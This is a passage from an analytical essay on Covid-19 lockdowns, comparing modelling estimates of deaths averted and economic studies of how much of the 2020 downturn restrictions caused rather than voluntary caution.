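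Johnston reports that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that ministers, too, had failed to grasp how scenario modelling differs from forecasting, and that Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, testified that scenarios "were not meant to be predictions". But ministers also had little else to go on. Mark Woolhouse, a professor at Edinburgh University, told the Inquiry that lockdown was a failure of public health policy and, as Michael Simmons reports in the *Spectator*, blamed the government for never asking the modellers for anything different. The obvious request would have been a scenario with a frightened public and no stay-at-home order.

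Simmons argues elsewhere that the prominent models were built on the assumption that only restrictions could bring R down, and he offers the Omicron variant as a test. In the winter of 2021, newspapers reported that deaths could reach 6,000 a day. England did not lock down, and the UK had a little over 30,000 Covid-19 deaths between November 2021 and June 2022, or about 125 a day. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because Omicron was milder than earlier variants and most adults had been vaccinated, which must explain some of the gap.

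### Three million lives or six thousand

In June 2020 Seth Flaxman and colleagues, also at Imperial, published an estimate in *Nature* of how many lives European governments had saved so far. NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) reports that 3.2 million people across eleven countries would have died by 4 May without measures such as closing businesses and telling people to stay at home. By this estimate, the measures had saved about 3.1 million lives, 470,000 of them in the UK.

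Flaxman's team used daily deaths to estimate earlier infections, and used those infections to estimate R in each country over time. They assumed that R changed only when a government introduced a measure, and that it changed immediately. If people had started avoiding restaurants in the same week, the model included the effect of their caution in the effect of the measure. For the baseline, the team kept R at its starting value and let only growing immunity slow the virus. The estimate of 3.1 million deaths averted therefore combines the effects of orders, advice and private fear, measured against the unmitigated scenario. Flaxman nevertheless told the BBC that "lockdown averted millions of deaths".

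The unmitigated scenario had changed since March. The estimated 470,000 lives saved in the UK plus the roughly 30,000 actual deaths imply half a million deaths by 4 May if the government had not acted, whereas the March simulation had the epidemic peaking in June. The later study started from a much higher R0, about 3.8. Over a fixed period, a faster-spreading virus causes many more deaths in the baseline, which greatly raises the estimate of lives saved.

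Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* acknowledged that governments had introduced their measures too close together to separate the effect of each. Kristian Soltesz and colleagues reran the original code and concluded in a reply in *Nature* that the measures had certainly helped, but that nobody could reliably say how much each had contributed. Flaxman's team at Imperial had attributed most of the fall in R to lockdown in ten of the eleven countries. Sweden's epidemic also slowed, but it had no lockdown, so the model had to attribute the fall there to something else.

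The economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke reached a figure hundreds of times smaller. Their meta-analysis pooled the results of studies that compared places with stricter and looser rules. In the 2023 version, they estimated that the average lockdown of spring 2020 in Europe and the United States reduced Covid-19 deaths by 3.2 percent, or about 6,000 deaths in Europe. They compared lockdowns with the lightest policy that any of these governments adopted, which relied mostly on recommendations.

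Their work also has serious weaknesses. The first version, in January 2022, gave a reduction of only 0.2 percent, and most of the weight in that average came from a single study. In 2023 the economists separately pooled studies of individual measures, which suggested 10.7 percent. They counted any compulsory measure as a lockdown, and Ferguson objected that by this definition the UK had been in lockdown continuously since March 2020. He also pointed out that governments tended to impose rules when deaths were already rising, and that deaths keep rising for weeks after infections fall. A study that handles this badly will show high mortality in places with strict rules and make it look as if the rules did little.

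A rough calculation shows how much of the disagreement comes from the comparator. About 130,000 people died in Flaxman's eleven countries by 4 May. If strict rules reduced deaths by 3.2 percent, about 134,000 would have died under the lightest policy, so the rules saved some 4,000 lives. The other estimate for the same countries is 3.07 million lives saved. If both estimates are right, the whole difference comes from the comparator, and private caution, official advice and the milder measures saved nearly all of the 3.07 million.

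If the meta-analysis were badly wrong, and deaths under the lightest policy would have been double the actual number, at 260,000, then the stricter rules saved 130,000 lives. That is about thirty times as many as the economists' percentage implies. Even then, the choice of comparator would account for 96 percent of the gap between the two studies. For errors in the meta-analysis to explain half of the gap, about 1.7 million people would have had to die by early May, even with large events banned and everyone urged to keep apart.

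This calculation assumes the 3.2 million figure, which nobody can check against events. But it does show that the two studies mostly estimate different things. A minister needed an estimate of deaths under a light policy, which Flaxman's team did not produce. Herby, Jonung and Hanke did, but their methods probably made it too low.

### A week earlier

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry estimated in November 2025 that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England. This addresses the narrower question of timing, rather than what would have happened without any action. The estimate comes from Ferguson's evidence and a 2021 paper by Knock and colleagues at Imperial, who fitted a model of transmission in care homes and the wider community to regional English data on deaths, hospital admissions and infections. When they reran the spring with earlier measures, estimated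 first-wave deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600. The 95 percent interval for the second figure was 15,900 to 38,400, so the model's range was about 10,000 to 33,000 fewer deaths.

The Inquiry wrote in its executive summary that modelling "has established" the reduction. In February 2026 Ed Humpherson, head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, objected in a letter to the Inquiry, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that this wording overstated how certain the finding was. More damagingly, he reported that Ferguson had confirmed to the regulator that the model brought forward by a week both the compulsory lockdown and the voluntary measures that the government had announced on 16 March. In the modelled scenario, people receive the voluntary advice on about 9 March and the lockdown order on the 16th. The Inquiry had presented the result as the effect of moving the lockdown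 order alone.

In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive. He noted that the main report had used more careful language and that the chair had relied on all the evidence rather than one model. On the second point, he replied that the paper had not made its treatment of the voluntary measures clear, and that the regulator's discovery "does not change the position". The discovery may not change the conclusion that the government acted too late, but it does mean that the 23,000 figure is the effect of an earlier response of every kind, and the share due to the order is unknown.

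The best-known critics of the figure are Carl Heneghan, who ran the Oxford centre that summarised the Imperial scenario in 2020, and his colleague Tom Jefferson. On the day the Inquiry reported, they complained in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* (2025) that the Inquiry took premises at face value and reached verdicts such as "too little, too late" without enough justification. According to Johnston, they later argued that the model mixed earlier legal restrictions with earlier voluntary changes. The regulator's letter supports this point. They also said the modelling was not a peer-reviewed study in a scientific journal. That is wrong, since Knock and colleagues published it in *Science Translational Medicine*.

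In *When the Curve Turned — and the Silence Began*, Heneghan and Jefferson argue mainly from dates. Covid-19 deaths in the UK peaked on 8 April, and death typically came three weeks after infection, so they place the peak in infections at around 18 March, five days before the lockdown. They also cite a study in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* which found that infections had peaked before 15 of 17 lockdowns in ten European countries, including all three in England. Counting back by a single average is crude, because some people die within days and others after two months. But other evidence also suggests an early peak. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) point out that deaths, intensive-care occupancy and ventilator use had all peaked by 10 April, while a graph shown to the prime minister on 24 March put the peak between 15 and 20 April.

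If those dates are right, people had cut their contacts enough to bring R below 1 before the government ordered them to, and an order on 16 March would have added less than the Inquiry supposed. Timing could still have mattered. In a statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson put the doubling time in mid-March at between 3.7 and 4.2 days. At that speed infections more than triple in a week. If whatever turned the epidemic, whether orders, advice or fear, had come seven days sooner, there would have been less than a third as many infections at that point. On that arithmetic alone, deaths would have fallen by around 70 percent, so the model's estimate of 48 percent is not unreasonably high.

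This is the best defence of the 23,000 figure, but it supports only the broader claim that an earlier response would have saved many lives, not the narrower claim about a compulsory order.

The dates also matter for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's view that a lockdown had become inevitable by 23 March. If infections were already falling, the epidemic would have receded for a while without one, though perhaps more slowly. But ministers could not have known this. Ferguson and colleagues had warned that the effect of any measure takes two to three weeks to appear in hospital figures, so on 23 March nobody could tell whether the advice of a week earlier was working. The Inquiry's chair made a similar point, saying that earlier restrictions would have left time to see their effect on infections. It is therefore fair to say that a lockdown looked inevitable to a government that had run out of time, but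 much less certain that infections would have kept rising without one.

### Did the Imperial team get it wrong?

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls the Imperial report a bad forecast and the one with the greatest impact on our lives. In *Into the Waves*, Recht (2026) writes that it gave three British death tolls without error bars: 510,000 for doing nothing, 250,000 for milder "mitigation" and 20,000 for "suppression", meaning measures strict enough to push R below 1. He notes that the actual toll was around 230,000.

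The figure of 20,000 deaths does not appear in the team's text. Their table for suppression with all four measures gives between 5,600 and 48,000 deaths, depending on R0 and how quickly the government reacts. The medical magazine Pulse traces the round number to the government's chief scientific adviser, who said in mid-March that 20,000 deaths would be a "good outcome". Ferguson told MPs on 25 March that the toll was unlikely to exceed 20,000. The researchers who used 510,000 as a baseline also attributed a best estimate of 20,000 to the Imperial team. Recht's figure is a reasonable shorthand, but he is wrong to present it as the report's single forecast.

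The periods also differ. The table covers two years, but the 230,000 matches a count that covers about three and a half. *The Return of the Covid Inquiry* (Trust the Evidence, 2023) records that a lawyer for the Inquiry gave that number in October 2023 for all UK deaths with Covid-19 on the death certificate. By the same measure, the total did not pass 200,000 until the summer of 2022, so a two-year comparison would narrow the gap but not come close to closing it.

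The difference in policy is larger. In the simulation, the government reimposes social distancing and closes schools and universities whenever weekly intensive-care cases pass a threshold, and these measures are in place for 55 to 85 percent of the two years. No British government followed such a rule. English schools reopened in September 2020, and ministers rejected a short lockdown that autumn. The Alpha variant of late 2020 also spread faster than the virus in any of the table's scenarios, where the highest R0 was 2.6. Vaccines, which the simulation left out, made the epidemic less severe.

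A fairer test uses only the first wave, when Britain did adopt something like the full package. England alone had about 48,000 deaths by 1 July 2020. The least favourable entry in the table is also 48,000, but for all of Great Britain over two years. Recht is right that the simulation was too optimistic about suppression, even over the period most favourable to it. One likely reason is that Britain started late, as the team had advised acting before weekly intensive-care admissions passed 200.

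Recht is also largely right about the error bars. The team varied R0 and the timing of measures but did not give a probability range for any death toll. He cites work by Edeling and colleagues, who varied the inputs of the same simulation and found that 20,000 deaths lay at the bottom edge of the 68 percent interval, well below the average result. He writes that it is "as if" the team had chosen parameters to make their policy look good. The evidence shows that the result was optimistic, but it doesn't show that the team intended this, and they described their assumptions about each measure as largely pessimistic.

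Recht's charge of advocacy has some merit. In *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, his evidence to the Inquiry, Ferguson (2023) said that scientific advisers should set out the likely effects of different policies and should not campaign for any of them. Yet his team had concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time" after estimating only deaths and hospital demand. Recht says the team gave the social and economic costs only one sentence, but he overlooks another, in which they wrote that these costs were enormous and might themselves damage health. Still, the team did not estimate the costs, and the Inquiry found that the governments had not examined them seriously either. Whether a strategy is viable depends on those costs, so the team's estimates could not support its conclusion.

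Recht expects defenders to say that Britain carried out the policy badly, and he rejects that excuse. He argues that a medical treatment works only if patients will take it, and that a real population "isn't what you wish it would be". This is Demsetz's objection to unattainable baselines, and it counts against recommending two years of on-and-off lockdown. It counts at least as heavily against the forecast of 510,000 deaths, which assumed that the British public would ignore thousands of deaths a day, but Recht does not apply it there. He treats 510,000 as the forecast for "doing nothing" and leaves out that assumption, as the Oxford summary did in March 2020.

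## How much of the economic damage did restrictions cause?

Between the start of March and mid-April 2020, American shops, restaurants and other consumer businesses lost about 60 percent of their visitors. Most stay-at-home orders took effect during the same weeks. Blaming the whole loss on the orders assumes that people changed their behaviour only when a government told them to, as Flaxman's team assumed in its study of infections. Economists could test that assumption because American counties and states acted on different dates and eight states never issued a general order.

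### Shops on either side of a border

The Quad Cities straddle the Mississippi. Moline and Rock Island are in Illinois, which issued a stay-at-home order on 20 March. Davenport and Bettendorf are across the river in Iowa, which never issued one. People on both sides faced much the same epidemic, so if the order caused shops to lose their customers, shops in Moline should have lost far more than those in Davenport.

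Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, made this comparison across the country and found only a small difference. They used location records from about 45 million mobile phones to count visits to 2.25 million businesses in 110 industries. When they compared each business before and after its county's order, the order appeared to cut visits by half. Allowing for Covid-19 deaths in the county shrank that estimate by a quarter. Comparing businesses only with others in the same week and the same commuting zone, an area within which people live and work, reduced it to about 7 percent. Before the orders, visits had been falling at nearly the same rate on both sides of county borders within these zones, as one would expect if people on both sides were equally afraid.

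Goolsbee and Syverson report that visits fell by 60 percentage points and that legal orders explain 7 of them. But the 7 is a percentage of the visits a shop would have had that week without the order. At the lowest point, visits were at about 41 percent of normal, and lifting the order would have raised them to about 44 percent, a gain of 3 points. If nobody had yet been afraid, the same order would have reduced visits by 7 points. The order's share of the collapse is therefore about 5 percent if one removes the order first, or about 12 percent if one removes the fear first. Goolsbee and Syverson's figure of "around one-tenth" lies between the two.

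Goolsbee and Syverson's estimate held up well when they tested it. It was almost the same whether the place across the border never had an order or imposed one later. Visits fell by 7.4 percent when governments imposed orders and rose by 6.8 percent when they repealed them. People had gone to the shops slightly more in the week before an order, which exaggerated the drop that followed, and allowing for this reduced the effect to 5.6 percent. In a later update, the two economists estimated the effect at 7.7 percent for the summer of 2020, when many states ended their orders, and 8.9 percent for the following autumn and winter, when several brought back orders or advisories.

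Other patterns in the data seem to reflect fear. At the low point, the busiest fifth of businesses in each industry had lost over 70 percent of their visits, while the quietest fifth had lost only about 45 percent. The gap was even wider among barbers, hotels and car repairers, which provide their services in person, so large shops moving their trade online cannot explain it. Visits also fell further in counties with more deaths. If that relationship holds for the country as a whole, the rise in deaths explains a drop of about 30 percent, or half the total drop. That still leaves a good part of the collapse that neither the orders nor local deaths explain. Goolsbee and Syverson call it voluntary because it remains after they subtract the effect of the orders.

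Restrictions could greatly reduce business for particular trades even when they barely changed how often people went out to spend money. Rules that closed or limited restaurants and bars cut visits to them by almost 30 percent and raised visits to food shops by 27 percent.

### What both sides of the border share

Comparing Moline with Davenport can't show the effect of anything that happened in both. Iowa never ordered people to stay at home, but its governor closed restaurants and bars to seated customers on 17 March, at about the same time as Illinois. A Davenport restaurant that lost its diners to that rule would count as evidence of what happens without a stay-at-home order. The 7 percent is the effect of adding a stay-at-home order to whatever restrictions both places already had. It is useful to a governor deciding whether to add such an order, but it is little help in estimating the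 cost of all restrictions together.

A stay-at-home order in one state can also alert people in the next state that the danger is serious, and some of them stay home too. Goolsbee and Syverson's results suggest that this happens. Declarations of a public health emergency, which gave governors money and powers but required almost nothing of shoppers, reduced visits. When stay-at-home orders were announced, customers moved from large shops to small ones, as they did when local deaths rose. If an order frightens people across the border, the border comparison counts that part of its effect as voluntary caution and understates the economic damage the order caused. Shoppers who cross the border to avoid an order would make the comparison overstate the damage, but the average distance that customers travelled did not rise.

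Shop visits are also an imperfect measure of output. The phone records don't show what people spent on each trip or what they bought online, and Goolsbee and Syverson left out factories, which customers don't visit. Fear of infection can keep customers away from a cinema, but few people avoid buying a washing machine because they fear catching the virus from the workers who assembled it. If a government closes the washing-machine factory, the order may therefore account for nearly all of the lost production. Orders probably matter more in such industries than in shopping, but the phone records don't measure how much more.

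### Sweden and its neighbours

Comparing whole countries avoids some of these problems, since one country's restaurant closures do not apply in another. Sheridan, Andersen and colleagues (2020) used transactions from a large Scandinavian bank to compare Denmark, which imposed significant restrictions, with Sweden, which imposed few. Spending dropped by around 25 percent in Sweden and by 4 percentage points more in Denmark, with a margin of error of about one point on each figure. Restrictions therefore account for about a seventh of the Danish fall. The preprint, *Pandemic, Shutdown and Consumer Spending* (2020), identifies the bank as Danske Bank, so the Swedes in the comparison are customers of a Danish bank and may not be typical of Swedes in general. Denmark also never issued a general stay-at-home order, so the 4 points reflect the effect of closures, and stricter restrictions might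 have reduced spending further.

*The lockdown effect* (Born, Dietrich and Müller, 2021) gives a rougher estimate for output itself. It uses a "synthetic" Sweden, a weighted average of other European countries that resembled the real Sweden before anyone imposed a lockdown. The mix is 30 percent Denmark, about a quarter each Finland and the Netherlands, 15 percent Norway and 4 percent Spain. The paper uses the word "lockdown" loosely, since only Spain among these countries ordered everyone to stay at home. The synthetic Sweden undergoes nine weeks of the closures and bans that Sweden's neighbours adopted.

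Sweden's growth was 0.61 points below its 2019 average in the first quarter of 2020 and 9.03 points below it in the second. The synthetic country's growth was 2.25 and 9.74 points below. The restrictions would therefore have lowered Sweden's growth by a further 1.64 points in the first quarter and 0.71 points in the second. Over the half-year, that is about a fifth of the synthetic country's decline.

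The split between the two quarters is odd, though. The imagined restrictions began on 15 March, so the first quarter contained only 17 days of them. Lowering output by 1.64 percent over the whole quarter would have required a drop of almost 9 percent on each of those days. The second quarter contained 47 days of restrictions, and the same arithmetic gives about 1.4 percent a day. Restrictions can hardly have done six times as much daily damage in March as in April and May. The estimates probably reflect other differences between the countries, since Born and colleagues chose the weights to match infections, population, age and urbanisation and did not try to match the economies. They describe their treatment of costs as a first pass, so these estimates deserve only limited weight.

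Sweden's trading partners had also closed much of their economies. A Swedish factory that lost orders because its German customers had shut was harmed by Germany's restrictions, not Sweden's. Sweden's experience therefore shows what happens when one country imposes lighter restrictions than its neighbours. There was no chance to observe what would have happened if every European government had done the same, but Europe would probably have lost less output than Sweden did, at least until people became more afraid of the epidemic.

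### Why some estimates are much larger

Studies of employment tend to find that restrictions caused more of the damage. Baek and colleagues attributed a quarter of the early American unemployment claims to stay-at-home orders. Gupta and colleagues attributed 60 percent of the fall in employment to the states' distancing policies as a whole, although Goolsbee and Syverson object that Gupta and colleagues could not rule out that the fall began before the policies. But *Japan's voluntary lockdown* reviews work by Rojas and colleagues, who found no statistically significant difference in new unemployment claims between states that had closed their schools and states that had not.

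| Estimate | What fell | Restrictions counted | Their share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goolsbee and Syverson | Visits to US businesses | Stay-at-home orders | About a tenth |
| Sheridan and colleagues | Spending in Denmark | Danish rules, compared with Sweden's | About a seventh |
| Born and colleagues | GDP, first half of 2020 | Neighbours' rules, compared with Sweden's | About a fifth |
| Baek and colleagues | US unemployment claims | Stay-at-home orders | A quarter |
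| Gupta and colleagues | US employment | All state distancing policies | 60 percent |

The estimates differ partly because the studies measure different things. Gupta and colleagues count every distancing policy a state adopted, while Goolsbee and Syverson isolate the stay-at-home order, which was usually one of the last. The estimates are also larger for jobs and output than for shopping, as one would expect if orders closed workplaces that customers had no reason to fear. Five studies are too few to prove either pattern.

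Estimates of the damage also depend on the statistical method. König and Winkler (2021), in *COVID-19: Lockdowns, Fatality Rates and GDP Growth*, examined 42 countries over the first three quarters of 2020. They used the strictness of each country's rules as a proxy for compulsion and its Covid-19 fatality rate as a proxy for fear. The fatality rate was important in two of their methods, but strictness mattered more in their panel regressions, which follow the same countries from quarter to quarter. The regressions also showed that growth partly caught up in the quarter after strict rules. But a country's own fatality rate is a poor measure of its fear. Greeks and Danes had watched Italian hospitals fill on television before many people had died in their own countries. If fear rises before local deaths do, and governments impose rules at the same time, this kind of regression will attribute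 some of the effect of fear to the rules.

Models of the whole economy have the same problem. In *The unequal effects of the health–economy trade-off during the COVID-19 pandemic*, fear cuts demand in customer-facing industries by 14 percent at the peak of the epidemic. The researchers warn that this figure cannot be taken as the effect of fear, because they fitted the model to data from a place with restrictions. Without restrictions, the model would have required more fear to produce the same behaviour. They therefore also tested one-tenth and ten times that level of fear, and the fall in demand ranged from 1 to 77 percent.

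One American model appears to show that lockdown made the economy better off. VoxEU's *The cost of staying open* puts the cost of the epidemic at 13.9 percent of a year's GDP without a lockdown and 12.2 percent with one. Both totals include medical bills and the work that sick people miss. In this model, lockdown reduces economic activity slightly further, but the total cost is lower because it prevents enough illness to outweigh that loss. The difference is not robust. The full paper, *The Cost of Staying Open* (Brzezinski, Kecht and Van Dijcke, 2020), gives 16.1 percent without a lockdown and 15.2 percent with one, which cuts the gap roughly in half.

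The same paper, using phone records from the same company, appears to directly contradict Goolsbee and Syverson. The first Covid-19 case in a county raised the share of phones that stayed at home all day by 1.28 percentage points, and a state's stay-at-home order raised it by 1.32. These similar figures don't show that orders did as much as voluntary caution, because the calculation subtracts everything that changed across the whole country on a given day. Both figures therefore leave out the alarm that spread through the United States in mid-March, including its effect on a person in Ohio who stopped going out after seeing the news from New York. The researchers accept that they have measured only a lower bound on the voluntary response, and the ratio of the two figures doesn't show how much of the total increase in staying at home came from each cause.

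### The influenza of 1918

The 1918 influenza epidemic seemed to offer a cleaner test, because American cities closed schools, churches and theatres on different dates and for different lengths of time. In the spring of 2020 the economists Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner published a widely noticed study of these cities. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Pandemic shutdowns work for the economy too*, they found that the places influenza hit hardest lost manufacturing jobs and output, and that cities which responded earlier, more forcefully and for longer recovered better. If so, restrictions caused none of the economic damage and repaired some of it.

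Andrew Lilley, Matthew Lilley and Gianluca Rinaldi soon replied, using figures they had collected for 1910 to 1917, that the cities with stricter measures had already been growing faster before the epidemic. The original result relied on growth between 1914 and 1919, two years when the government surveyed manufacturing, and most of that period came before the epidemic. Many of the cities with stricter measures were in the West, which was booming and which influenza reached late enough for officials to prepare. After allowing for the earlier trends, the three economists estimated an effect of about zero, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out either a substantial harm or a substantial benefit.

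This is an unusual form of the before-and-after mistake, because it credits school closures with growth that a city would have had anyway. Correia, Luck and Verner later made the weaker claim, in a 2022 article in the *Journal of Economic History*, that the measures did not make the downturn worse. Trade journals that described business conditions during the epidemic support this weaker claim, according to ProMarket's *Social distancing laws cause only small losses of economic activity* (2020).

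Even the weaker claim is hard to apply to 2020. The closures of 1918 mostly lasted weeks, and cities did not order all their residents to stay at home. The 1918 influenza also killed many working-age adults, so measures that saved lives did much more to preserve the workforce than they did during the Covid-19 pandemic.

### If orders changed little, did they also save few lives?

In April 2020 two economists, David Henderson and Justin Wolfers, debated whether the American lockdowns should end. Henderson wanted people to distinguish lockdown from social distancing in general because, he argued, much of the protection came from precautions people were taking anyway. Wolfers accepted the distinction but replied that if 90 percent of the distancing would have happened without an order, the benefits of the lockdown are "only 10% as large, but so are the ...". Henderson therefore could not use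 voluntary caution to lower the estimate of lives saved without also lowering the estimate of economic cost.

Henderson (2020) denied ever accepting the 90 percent figure. In the debate he had put the loss of output at $1.6 trillion and said that probably more than half of it, or at least $800 billion, was due to lockdown. He later conceded that Wolfers was probably right about how to measure a quarter's loss of GDP, but this does not affect the share. He wrote that he would not have bothered to debate if he had thought the share was only a tenth. His position is consistent, but he and Wolfers disagree about how large the share was. Later evidence on shopping is much closer to Wolfers's figure, though Henderson could cite Gupta and colleagues on employment.

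Wolfers's argument helps identify mixed baselines. People mix baselines when they cite Goolsbee and Syverson to show that lockdowns did almost no economic damage, but use Flaxman's figure of 3.1 million to show how many lives lockdowns saved. They also do so when they cite Herby, Jonung and Hanke's estimate that lockdowns prevented 3 percent of deaths, but blame strict rules for the whole recession.

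But restrictions' share of the economic damage need not equal their share of the reduction in infections. The two would be equal if preventing a contact by order cost the economy as much, and stopped as much infection, as people giving one up voluntarily. One reason they might differ, Wolfers said, is that the tenth of people who ignored the danger until the order came "may well be the super-spreaders".

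The epidemic model shows how much that could matter. Suppose nine people in ten cut their contacts to 30 percent of normal without being told, and the other one carries on as before. The average is then 37 percent of normal, and an order that brings the last tenth into line lowers it to 30. The order is responsible for 7 of the 70 points by which contacts have fallen, exactly a tenth, and if spending follows contacts it is responsible for a tenth of the economic cost. But people who go out a lot are both likelier to catch the virus and likelier to pass it on. If a is each person's contacts as a share of normal, and people meet others in proportion to how much those others go out, then at the start of an epidemic

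R = R0 × (average of a²) ÷ (average of a)

With an R0 of 2.4, R is 1.17 before the order and 0.72 after it. Over two months, daily infections would more than quadruple without the order and fall by about 95 percent with it, though the order accounts for only a tenth of the economic cost. These numbers are invented, and the order would help less in practice, because the cautious majority would relax as infections fell and the boldest people are often the least likely to obey.

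An order can also restrict contacts that hardly spread the virus. One of Henderson's readers gave the example of an engineer who needs to use equipment in an empty office. A ban on non-essential work applies to him as well as to nightclubs, but keeping him out has an economic cost and almost no effect on infection. By contrast, the diversion of customers from restaurants to food shops leaves the total number of visits nearly unchanged. Goolsbee and Syverson note that it could still slow the virus if restaurants are more dangerous than food shops.

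Syverson still sees an economic case for restricting contact further, despite the small effect on visits, because people ignore much of the risk they pose to others, he told Chicago Booth. Equitable Growth's *COVID-19 lockdown policy in the United States* also defends restrictions, but it goes too far in calling the fall in spending they cause a benefit rather than a cost. Restrictions work by reducing visits, but restaurants still lose income, and that loss has no health benefit if nobody in the dining room would have been infected.

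Estimates for Sweden allow a rough comparison of the two shares. Born and colleagues estimated that their nine weeks of restrictions would have cut Swedish deaths up to September 2020 by 38 percent, from 5,795 to 3,573. This figure can't be compared directly with the restrictions' one-fifth share of lost output to test Wolfers's rule, because the denominators differ. The fifth is a share of all the output lost to caution and restrictions, while the 38 percent is a share of the deaths that remained after Swedes had already taken precautions. Under the Imperial team's assumptions, an unmitigated epidemic would have killed about 74,000 Swedes. Caution, advice and Sweden's own mild rules prevented some 68,000 of those deaths, and the extra restrictions would have prevented another 2,200, or about 3 percent of the total. So the restrictions would have accounted for a smaller share of the deaths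 prevented than of the output lost. They might still have been worthwhile, since that depends on the value of 2,200 lives and not on the proportions.

Both of these estimates are shaky, and Herby (2026), who co-wrote the sceptical meta-analysis, directly challenges the one for deaths. In *A Critique of Synthetic Control Method Studies on Covid-19 Policy*, he argues that 13 days of early data are too few to show that two countries were on the same path. He also tested the method on Sweden, where regions take their winter holiday in different weeks. People in regions with the holiday in the last week of February brought home more infections from the Alps. Herby divided Sweden into four imaginary countries by holiday week and built a synthetic version of each. All four had the same policy, so a sound method should have estimated a similar number of deaths from the lack of a lockdown in each.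 The estimated effect was large only in the regions with the late-February holiday.

His test used excess deaths and several years of earlier data, so it did not exactly repeat Born and colleagues' analysis, but it gives a good reason to think that some of their 38 percent reflects how widely the virus had spread before anyone acted. Latour, Peracchi and Spagnolo (2022), in *Assessing alternative indicators for Covid-19 policy evaluation, with a counterfactual for Sweden*, estimated about 40 percent using other measures of deaths, but they matched the countries over only 15 days, so their similar result does not rule out this problem.

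### Obeying a rule without fearing a fine

All these calculations separate what people chose to do from what the law made them do. Evidence from Ireland suggests that many people chose to do what the law also required. Griffin's *Irish public acting together more effective in halting spread of covid* (2 November 2026) reported on the final discussion event of the country's official Covid-19 evaluation, where attendees heard that deterrents had a "really, really small" effect on what people did.

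Research by Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute (ESRI) points to the same conclusion. Every two weeks, ESRI asked a representative sample of 1,000 people to reconstruct what they had done the previous day, eventually collecting 36,000 surveys from more than 8,000 adults. Its *Promoting a nationwide collective response* (2025) reports that people's behaviour depended much more on whether they found the rules coherent and easy to follow, and on how far they thought others were complying, than on how likely they thought they were to be caught and fined. Most of them also did not feel coerced. The Journal's *Ireland's Covid measures consistently less restrictive than majority wanted* reports that Pete Lunn, who led the research, told a parliamentary committee that the overwhelming majority would have preferred stricter measures.

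The surveys show that enforcement added little, but not that Ireland could have done without the rules. They compare people who feared a fine with people who did not, and both groups lived under the same law, so the surveys can't show how the same people would have behaved without rules. Clear rules and the belief that others were following them were two of the things that mattered most, and a law can supply both. A pub closed by order is also closed to customers who never think about the fine. If the Irish government had kept the rules and dropped the penalties, it might have seen much the same behaviour and much the same loss of trade.

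## Is there a trade-off between health and the economy at all?

In 2020 many economists denied that governments had to choose between health and the economy. People who hold this view often call it a false choice. According to an essay in ProMarket, several hundred economists in Australia wrote in an open letter that they rejected the idea of easing restrictions and risking lives to spare the economy, and a large number in Switzerland used an open letter to urge their government to do more to control the disease.

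### The false-choice argument and the reply

The argument has four premises:

1. When infections rise, people stay away from shops, restaurants and workplaces, whatever the government orders.
2. An uncontrolled epidemic therefore damages the economy.
3. Restrictions reduce infections, and with them the fear that keeps customers at home.
4. The damage that restrictions prevent in this way is greater than the damage they do.

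If all four are true, restrictions leave the economy better off and there is no trade-off. The first two have good support, including Goolsbee and Syverson's evidence that most American customers stayed away without being ordered to. The third is true of any restriction that works. The fourth does not follow from the others, and people who make the argument often leave it out. *The unequal effects of the health-economy tradeoff during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Pangallo, Aleta and colleagues, 2022) summarises the position as the belief that the economy could not recover until the virus had fallen to very low levels. Even if that is right, a particular restriction could cost the economy more than it contributes to the recovery.

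The ProMarket essay supports the fourth premise by arguing that restricting activity today reduces infections tomorrow, so fewer restrictions may be needed later. It says cost-benefit studies almost always ignore this benefit. It compares delaying restrictions to putting off a painful dental appointment, which makes the eventual treatment worse. The comparison is a good reason to act early, but it doesn't show how strict the restrictions should be. The essay accepts this, and says that managing the epidemic well need not mean reducing infection at any cost.

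The opposing argument is that every extra restriction involves a loss because, if it has any effect, it stops people from doing something they value enough to do despite the risk. *Welfare economics of managing an epidemic* (2021) contrasts epidemics with financial crises and natural disasters, in which governments try to soften an unwanted shock. In an epidemic, as in a war, they deliberately sacrifice part of the economy for another purpose. If they start with the measures that prevent the most infection for the least money, each further measure will also prevent less infection for the same money than the last.

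This argument has a gap too, because a restriction may bring back some business by making people less afraid. The effect of one more restriction on output is:

change in output = activity that returns as fear falls − activity that the restriction stops

The false-choice argument holds only if a restriction brings back more trade than it stops, and the opposing argument holds only if the reverse is true. Neither will hold for every restriction. Closing crowded nightclubs early in an outbreak could well bring back more trade than it stops, but closing building sites when hardly anyone is infected almost certainly could not.

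### The frontier

Besley and Stern (2020), in *The Economics of Lockdown*, draw a curve with lives saved on one axis and protected incomes on the other. Along part of the curve, lives and incomes rise together, so there is no trade-off there. Beyond that part, a country can save more lives only by giving up income.

A response is efficient if no available alternative has both fewer deaths and a smaller economic loss. The efficient responses form a frontier, where a government can reduce deaths only by accepting a larger economic loss, and vice versa. A government with a badly run response is short of the frontier and can improve both outcomes.

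The invented country illustrates both positions. Locking down a week sooner would have meant fewer deaths and a smaller loss of output. Once that week had passed, every reduction in deaths meant a larger loss of output. A critic looking back is therefore right that the country could have done better on both, but a minister deciding after that week faces a real trade-off.

*How to design virus containment policies*, which models the German epidemic, gives a more realistic example of an inefficient response. Some simulated governments wait until infections are high, impose a strict lockdown and then reopen fully. Other policies lead to both fewer deaths and a smaller loss of GDP than this approach. The efficient policies respond when infections are low, and a weak lockdown that stays in place is nearly as efficient. Switching between strict lockdown and full reopening also makes the economic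 loss much harder to predict.

### An American frontier

The best-known attempt to quantify the frontier is *The Great Lockdown and the Big Stimulus*, by Fu, Kaplan and colleagues (2020). They combined an epidemic model with a model of the American economy in which households differ in their savings, occupations and ability to work from home. People in the model voluntarily avoid workplaces and places like restaurants as deaths rise, even without a lockdown. The economists called the resulting curve the "pandemic possibility frontier".

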